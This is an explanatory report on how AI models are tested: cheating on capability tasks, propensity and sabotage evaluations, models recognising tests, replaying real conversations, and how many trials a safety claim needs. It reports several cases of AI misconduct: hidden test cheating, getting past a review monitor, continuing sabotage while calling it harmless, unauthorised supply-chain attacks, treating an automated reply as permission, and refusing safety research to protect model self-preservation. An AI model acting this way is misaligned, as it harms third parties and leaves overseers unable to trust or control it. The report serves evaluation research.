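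Testers cannot reliably detect cheating by asking the model. The models did not always admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not reveal the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that counted as cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of them in 40% of cases. Testers therefore have to examine the models' actions, which takes time when a single attempt can run to millions of tokens.

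More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and UK AISI thinks the details of training matter a great deal. METR believes the harness's prompts and the task's wording also affect how often models cheat. The most persistent attempt to cheat in UK AISI's study came in a task that the institute had accidentally made impossible.

### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, cheating made one of the best-known measures of AI progress almost unusable. METR uses software tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used over 100 tasks, each of which would take a person between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness, and its estimate of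 the model's time horizon depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

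Counting cheating as failure stops a model from getting credit for work it has not done, but it can lead evaluators to underestimate the danger, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with an ability it never showed. Discarding the attempts avoids both mistakes, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that could have been most informative. A better solution is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, if there is enough time before release.

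Cheating can also be evidence of a different ability. Some of Sol's attempts exploited flaws in the test environment, which takes skill. A tester measuring ordinary programming should not count these attempts as successes, but a tester worried about hacking should take them into account.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI, which both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. Such evidence is reasonable to rely on when a threshold is far off, but it would be weak support for a claim about a nearby threshold, because some models are well above the trend. A month earlier, UK AISI had reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above its own trend for cyber tasks.

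### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Automated tests of a model's abilities do not measure what people can do with its help, and some dangers depend on that. By December 2025, UK AISI had found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These findings do not show that a novice with such a model could carry out the experiments.

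Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. One group of 77 could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

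The study had most of the features of a formal trial, including a main outcome registered in advance and assessors who did not know which group had produced each sample. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the sessions ended, but before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the change to favour a particular result.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no significant difference, but its results are compatible with models more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

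The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural stages the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

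The results of the written tests and the laboratory work probably differ partly because experts write the test questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The models often recommended incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The participants may also have got less from the models than practised users would, since they had only four hours of training in using them and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for advice. But those who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped.

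The trial is also an outdated guide to current models. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and could use GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked requests do not explain the weak results. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

A developer would have to delay a new model's release for months to get this kind of evidence about it. The developer could instead run the trial on a model already on sale and use automated tests to estimate how much more capable the new one is. That would be faster, but it assumes that higher test scores lead to similar gains in the laboratory, which the 2025 trial gives good reason to doubt.

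## Testing what a model tends to do

Every model that UK AISI has checked for cheating has tried to cheat in its tests. In a propensity evaluation, testers deliberately give a model an opportunity to cheat or otherwise misbehave, without asking it to, and measure how often it does.

The result is harder to generalise than a capability score. A model that behaves well in one situation may behave badly in another, so a rate of misbehaviour applies only to situations like those tested.

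### How testers build a propensity evaluation

Testers need a realistic scenario that contains a temptation or an obstacle, instructions that do not ask for misbehaviour, and a rule for judging what the model did. For example, in one test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model is doing office work in Codex, where a second model called Auto-review checks risky commands. The test starts just after Auto-review has blocked a command, with an instruction not to try anything similar. The model can stop, look for a safer way to do the task, retry much the same command, or exploit a bad configuration of Auto-review to get past it. OpenAI counts the last two as failures.

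GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, failed in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never failed. Nearly all of Sol's failures were retries. Counting only the runs in which it exploited the bad configuration would have cut its failure rate to 0.3%, so readers need to know what counts as a failure to interpret the rate.

OpenAI used the same approach with other obstacles and temptations.

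| What the model meets | What counts as misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command that Auto-review has blocked | Retrying it or getting past Auto-review | 5% | 0% |
| An access error or a content restriction | Working around it | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking problem, with an easier target that is off limits | Attacking the easier target | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board with improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |
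| Office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions | Harm such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak | 18.8% | 3.4% |

These rates are useful for comparing the two models but not for predicting how often either will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI chose the hacking problems for their difficulty and repeatedly revised the message-board test to provoke the behaviour it was looking for. It also ran the tests without the protections used with the released model. In the office tasks, a written policy on when to ask the user for approval cut Sol's rate to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%.

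A developer can also spoil a propensity test by training the model on it, since the model may learn to pass the test without behaving better elsewhere. OpenAI built the tests of blocked commands and access errors after Astra's training had ended. It designed the test with the forbidden target after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and says it did not create matching training exercises. But Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the zero in that test is some evidence that the effects of this training extended to a new situation.

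### UK AISI's tests of research sabotage

AI companies increasingly use their own models to help with research, including research on safety. A model that did this work badly could make later models less safe without the company noticing. UK AISI has therefore built simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has chances to sabotage the work.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute builds the scenarios. Each combines a research goal, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, with a task, such as producing training data or summarising experiments. The researchers also vary whether the work would change the model under test or a different one, and whether the model works alone or with a user. They can then see which of these choices affect the model's behaviour.

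A second model, called the evaluator, follows a written description of the scenario. It plays the user and makes up the tools' output. If the model under test refuses or suspects it is being tested, the evaluator can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Another model then looks for sabotage in the transcripts, and people review what it flags.

In the first study, which covered three Claude models and GPT-5, every flagged transcript that people reviewed was a false alarm. The models had mostly given reasonable justifications for doing less than the best possible work. The researchers also had difficulty tuning the automated judge because they had no confirmed examples of sabotage for it to find.

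The judge may miss some sabotage, because sabotaged research can look honest. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of papers, describes an experiment in which auditors looked for deliberate flaws in the code of AI safety studies. Given one sabotaged and one honest version, the best AI auditor would rate the sabotaged one more suspicious about 77% of the time, and people with AI help would do so about 68% of the time. UK AISI's reviewers have an easier job, because they know where each scenario offers a chance to cheat.

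UK AISI repeated its tests with 297 scenarios in a study published in April 2026. A paper by Kirk, Souly and colleagues and a blog post by the institute describe the study, both under the title *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. The institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. None of them sabotaged the research without prompting.

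Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also almost never refused to help. In the earlier study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused, sometimes arguing that a model's self-preservation was worth protecting or that a model should not take part in its own training. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help UK AISI's staff format the scenarios. An open refusal is much less dangerous than hidden sabotage, but it limits what testers can learn, because a model that declines a task never gets the chance to sabotage it. The later study is therefore more informative, although neither study found sabotage.

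According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Mythos Preview only partly completed 33.3% of the tasks, and Opus 4.7 only partly completed 13.7%. The models openly left the final steps, such as starting an experiment, to a human because those steps were hard to reverse. A rule that counted any unfinished work as sabotage would have produced an alarming and misleading result.

The April study added a "continuation" test, in which the model takes over a task after another model has begun to sabotage it. UK AISI measured how often the model actively continued the sabotage instead of ignoring or correcting it. The rate was 7% for Mythos Preview, 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage with explicit reasoning, it presented the work as harmless although its reasoning was about sabotage, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6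 and Sonnet 4.6.

UK AISI treats this as less direct evidence because a model might never meet such a situation in real use, though it could if several models shared a project and one inherited another's work. All four models scored zero on the unprompted test, so this test can reveal differences between them that the unprompted one cannot. But nobody yet knows whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

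The study covers only one kind of harm in a limited set of scenarios. A model might also sabotage research only when confident nobody would catch it. The most serious problem is that all four models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when UK AISI asked them to.

### Two simulations of GPT-6 Astra

Two simulations of GPT-6 Astra from September 2026 seem to contradict each other. OpenAI's simulation used 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. For each task, OpenAI removed the final reply from the conversation and had Sol and Astra each write a new one. Another model imitated the software tools' responses, so neither Sol nor Astra could damage a real system.

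An automated monitor then gave each reply a severity level from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 is for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol 73, and neither received any at level 4. Astra also received flags at levels 1 and 2 on fewer tasks, 13.62% compared with 19.46% for Sol. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. In one case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages.

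UK AISI placed Astra in a very difficult simulated cybersecurity challenge. Earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. The institute tested whether the model would go beyond the challenge and carry out a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people's systems use. It based the scenario on real cases, and had found agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own cyber tests.

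UK AISI published its findings on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The institute had switched off the classifiers that would normally block this activity.

| | OpenAI's simulation | UK AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
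| Situation | Ordinary coding tasks from employees | A very hard cyber challenge, with internet access apparently left on |
| What counted | Any action at severity level 3 or above | A completed supply-chain attack |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.135% of tasks | 6.3% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.063% of tasks | 29.2% of runs |

OpenAI's system card, first published on 3 September, gives a lower figure from UK AISI's evaluation. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. Neither the system card nor Help Net Security explains why this differs from the 29.2% figure. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI wrote the card, so it may have changed the scenarios or the scoring.

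When UK AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell from 60 in 499 to 2 in 500. Even without the explicit wording, Astra had often considered the limits of its task, and still went beyond them. It also asked for permission in 81% of runs in a subset that UK AISI examined. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Help Net Security reports that Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

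### Why both results can be true

OpenAI measured how often Astra misbehaves across everyday work, while UK AISI measured how often it misbehaves in one rare and tempting situation. A model can misbehave less on average but more in a rare situation, because that situation barely affects the average.

In the table, Astra's misbehaviour rate is about 0.07 percentage points lower than Sol's in ordinary tasks and about 23 points higher in the cyber challenge. If those rates held generally, Astra would misbehave less often overall as long as such challenges made up fewer than about 1 task in 320. But this calculation treats all serious misbehaviour as equally harmful, and a single attack on widely used software could do far more damage than dozens of unauthorised look-ups in a company's own systems.

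The two tests also measured different things. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so some of the gap between Astra and Sol could reflect Astra's greater skill. Skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because UK AISI also found that Astra took a wider range of unsanctioned actions, and took them more often, including some that need little technical skill, such as creating fake identities.

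The result is more surprising because in OpenAI's own test with a forbidden target, Sol attacked the target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. Both tests involved a very hard cyber problem and a shortcut outside the rules, yet the models ranked in opposite orders. Astra seems to have learned not to attack the system that runs a test without learning to leave other people's software alone. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to write some of the scenarios.

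At launch, OpenAI described Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". The evidence supports the narrower claim that Astra behaves better in ordinary coding work and in most of OpenAI's own tests, but worse in at least one kind of difficult security work where the limits are vague. This claim is also more useful to a company deciding how to release the model, because it suggests, for example, that customers who use Astra for security work should state the limits explicitly and have a person answer its requests for permission. The results may not apply to later versions, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which UK AISI had tested for hacking ability by December, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

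### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters because the model may then behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Researchers measure it in two main ways. They can search the model's answers and written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which Souly and colleagues call unprompted awareness. Or they can ask the model directly, for example which of two transcripts comes from a test, or, at the end of a task, whether that task was a test. This prompted measure shows whether a model can recognise a test, but not whether it was thinking about being tested while it worked. The unprompted measure can miss awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

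The two measures can give very different results. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in 21.7% of UK AISI's unprompted sabotage runs. When asked afterwards, every model in the study identified all the sabotage transcripts as tests.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with real use of the model. It also measures "metagaming", the model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored.

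| Measure | In conventional tests | In real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A model identifies the transcript as a test when asked | 98.9 to 100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 1.2 to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning considers grading or monitoring | 0.84 to 76% | 0.12% |

The models often recognised tests from clues in their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Better testing software can remove some of these clues. UK AISI made its simulation closely imitate Claude Code and ran ordinary tasks through it. Even the best model could distinguish the results from real use with only 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

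The sabotage scenarios remained easy to recognise as tests because the tasks were unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues argue that this may be unavoidable, since companies do not yet give models many such tasks. They add that recognition matters less if the same task would also make the model suspicious in real use. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test would then behave well there too, at least until such tasks became routine.

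### What evaluation awareness does to a test result

A developer who uses a propensity test to predict behaviour after release assumes that the model would act in the same way in a similar real situation. Evaluation awareness weakens this assumption, and a little algebra shows by how much. Suppose the model recognises a share *a* of the runs as tests and misbehaves at a rate *t* in those runs. In the other runs, which it takes to be real, it misbehaves at a rate *u*. The test measures the overall rate *m*:

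*m* = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

The developer wants to know *u*. Since *t* cannot be negative, *u* is at most *m* / (1 − *a*). If the model recognises few of the runs, this limit is close to the measured rate and the test is informative. If it recognises nearly all of them, even a very low measured rate is compatible with frequent misbehaviour in real use.

In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. If Astra had recognised half its runs as tests, its rate in the rest could be at most 0.34%, still far below Sol's 36%. If it had recognised 99% of them, the rate in the rest could be as high as 17%.

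Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning effort. At the next level down, it did so in 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. These figures count only explicit mentions, so the true rate of test awareness may be higher. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, partly because Apollo had only three days for its tests.

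Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may be careless if it believes that nothing it does can hurt anyone. In UK AISI's supply-chain test, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. It would still not be fully reassuring, because in earlier incidents models from other companies wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated before they acted outside their limits.

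Evaluation awareness therefore widens the range of real-world behaviour compatible with a test result, but it does not prove that a good result is false or a bad one exaggerated. A model may mention that it is being tested and then act as if the situation were real, so testers need to find out whether recognising the test changed its behaviour. OpenAI uses a monitor to look for signs of this in the model's reasoning, but this depends on the model stating its reasoning fully and honestly.

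Differences in awareness of being tested can also distort a comparison between models. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Unspoken awareness is harder to rule out, but Astra would have had to recognise more than half the tasks as tests for its rate of serious flags when unaware to match Sol's measured rate.

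The essay *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, published on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the improvements OpenAI presents as good news may be warning signs. This suspicion is hard to disprove with tests that a model can recognise. But if a critic counts both good and bad behaviour as evidence of danger, no result could prove the critic wrong, so it is better to look for tests that the model is less likely to recognise.

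### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation is the main attempt to build such tests. The developer gives the new model the beginnings of real conversations, rather than invented scenarios, and checks how it replies, so the test material looks like ordinary use. OpenAI's test of Astra on 54,218 coding tasks was one example. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI studied how well the method had predicted the behaviour of earlier models in ChatGPT.

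The developer first draws a random sample of recent conversations with an older model and removes information that could identify the users. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Automated auditors then search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, finalises the instructions for the automated graders, and measures how often each kind occurs. It uses these rates to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in each way after release. Once the model is released, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with it and publishes how accurate the forecast was.

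Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at results from real use, though they had updated their software after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

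For problems whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a conventional set of difficult prompts. This comparison includes only the kinds of misbehaviour that the difficult prompts tested. Across all 20 kinds, the method was right 84% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a developer cannot know before release which problems will change that much.

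The method predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Their forecasts were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. They did better for larger changes, and were more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer could reasonably use the method to identify likely changes, while treating the exact figures with caution.

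The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's. They estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if they had perfectly copied ChatGPT's environment. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is also the method's best success at finding a new behaviour. A retrospective audit of simulated conversations with that model showed that the method would have revealed the behaviour before release.

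The replayed conversations also reduced evaluation awareness. On all three measures in the table above, GPT-5.2's rates in simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real conversations, while conventional tests produced rates many times higher.

Replaying a chat is easier than replaying the work of an agent, which may call tools hundreds of times and change files. The developer cannot run an untested model on live systems, so it needs another model to simulate them. In a study of about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's employees, Williams and colleagues gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right moment, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. They asked a judge to pick the real conversation from a pair. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5%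 when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For the simulation of Astra, the figure was 42.6%, so a judge could still notice some differences.

Only the developer has users' recent conversations with its product, which is a further problem for outside testers. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. With this data, the method predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, and its forecasts of rates were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Outside testers could therefore use public data to roughly check a developer's claims, but probably not to settle a close decision.

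The method works only if the graders recognise misbehaviour. To identify deception, they often rely on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative in future models. The old conversations also reflect how people used the previous model. If the new model can do much more, people will give it different tasks, and the sample will contain few of them.

Rare disasters are the hardest to find. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this in the calculation, but that doesn't help if no past conversation contains the dangerous situation. To learn what a model will do when it faces a nearly impossible challenge and discovers that it can access the internet, a developer still has to build that situation,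 as UK AISI did for Astra.

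## How many trials a safety claim needs

When a test finds no failures, the number of trials determines how high the model's failure rate could still plausibly be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of trials, and the result of one trial has no influence on the next. The chance that a single trial goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

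(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure. If the true rate were above that bound, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the model's rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the testers knew about the model beforehand. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

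| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 54,000 | 0.0056% | 56 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

OpenAI's simulation of Astra's coding work had about 54,000 tasks, and the monitor flagged no actions at the highest severity level. Even if the monitor missed nothing, that result is compatible with one such action in every 18,000 tasks. To claim a rate of at most one in a million, OpenAI would have needed about 3 million clean trials. UK AISI's cyber attempts with a large token budget cost an average of $10 each, and at that price 3 million trials would cost $30 million.

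A test that allows no failures will also reject many good models. A model that fails once in 2 million uses is twice as safe as a target of one in a million, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it must be nearly 60 times safer than the target. If testers plan in advance to allow one failure, they need about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim.

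### Small rates and many uses

Even a very low failure rate can produce many failures in a popular product. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully. It would average one harmful answer a day. If *p* is the failure rate, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 63% for a single day and over 99.9% for a week. With a billion queries a day, the same model would give about 1,000 harmful answers daily.

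A developer can therefore calculate how many trials it needs from the number of failures it would tolerate. If it would tolerate ten failures a year and expects a billion uses in that time, the failure rate can be at most one in 100 million, and demonstrating that takes about 300 million trials without a failure.

Many safety tests take only one answer to each question, so they miss failures that would appear if the question were repeated. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

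### What ten attempts can show

Testers can calculate a similar range when a model succeeds in some attempts and fails in others. For example, the early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. If the true success rate were at the lower end, three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the same is true of three or fewer successes at the upper end.

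The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap a great deal. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none of its ten attempts, but its true success rate could have been as high as 26%. The rule of three gives 30% instead, because it is a rough approximation with so few trials.

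Ten attempts were too few to rank the two checkpoints or to show that Opus 4.6 could not do the task. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many attempts. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would give an interval of 21% to 40%.

### When to stop testing

Long attempts are expensive, so testers want to stop once they have learned enough. But they can mislead themselves if they keep testing until they get a good result. Suppose a model fails 0.3% of the time, and a developer wants a clean run of 1,000 trials, meaning one with no failures. Each run has about a 5% chance of being clean. If the developer starts again after every failure and reports only the clean run, it has a 64% chance of getting one within 20 tries.

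Testers can avoid this problem by fixing a stopping rule in advance. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces optstop, a free tool that applies such rules during a test. The tool keeps updating a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true score given the results so far. It stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise the test runs to its planned end. The tool combines information from related tasks to make good use of limited data, while allowing for the model to be better at some tasks than others.

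In trials on public benchmarks, including mathematics and writing, optstop saved 57 to 97% of the planned runs without changing the overall conclusions. *Knowing When to Stop*, the accompanying paper by Toby Pilditch, describes a typical test as 200 tasks with ten repetitions of each. UK AISI acknowledges that the savings would be smaller if the original plan had included fewer runs.

Optstop is better suited to measuring ability than to proving that a failure is very rare. After 100 trials without a failure, the estimated failure rate may hardly be changing, but its upper bound is still 3%. Optstop sensibly requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, since a single rare success may be what the testers are looking for. However, it cannot go beyond the planned number of trials. If the testers planned 2,000 trials, those trials cannot establish a failure rate as low as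 one in a million under any stopping rule.

### How the assumptions break

The rule of three assumes that every trial is an independent sample of real use. If a tester asks 100 questions ten times each, and the model always handles a given question the same way, the 1,000 trials contain only 100 independent results. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3% instead of 0.3%.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to answer harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the models under test. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, once in roughly 8 million tries. For one rewording, the estimate was 28%. A tester who saw 10,000 harmless answers to the original request would have learned almost nothing about the reworded one.

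Test conditions may also differ from real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, so test inputs have to represent those in real use. Use also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may partly explain this.

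Attackers look for wording that works, so the average failure rate over ordinary questions does not limit their success. Even an attacker who only repeats one request can succeed, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. If each attempt works one time in 1,000, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Limiting how often a user can try and monitoring for repeated attempts may therefore help more than slightly reducing the failure rate.

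Changing the model makes the old trials less useful. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse that fault could be. Engineers can gain confidence in the repair only by running the software for a long time without a failure. A developer that finds one harmful answer in 3 million trials and retrains the model cannot simply drop that failure and count the other trials as evidence for the retrained model.

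Finally, testers have to notice the failures. If a grader catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles. Williams and colleagues allowed for missed failures when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT replies. They assumed their audit would recognise a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and that there could be up to ten new kinds. Their detection threshold was about 0.003%, nearly seven times the bound from the rule of three.

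### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced these limits long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

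The requirement is strict because aircraft fly for a very long time in total. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation for a similar limit, one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met that limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Engineers had hoped to save time by extrapolating from how quickly software improved as they fixed it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found that debugging gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first and the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the estimated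 time between failures less than fourfold.

Testing two safeguards separately takes fewer trials than testing them together, but their failure rates can be multiplied only if they fail independently. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times, and a filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. A developer could check each rate with about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the failures were independent, the two together would fail once in a million times, but a cleverly disguised request may fool both. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to using several separately written programs as backups for one another. At such low failure rates, engineers could not run enough tests to confirm that the programs failed independently.

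RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) examined how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the distance needed to demonstrate differences in severe outcomes at hundreds of millions of miles. Road crashes in the United States kill roughly one person for every 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no worse.

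Lin and colleagues also describe a study of 7.14 million miles by Waymo's driverless cars. Even if nobody had died during those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would have been about 42 per 100 million miles, far above the rate for human drivers. The study compared crashes, which are much more common than deaths, so the comparison needed fewer miles. AI testers can also measure frequent minor failures, but a low rate of these is useful evidence about disasters only if the two have similar causes.

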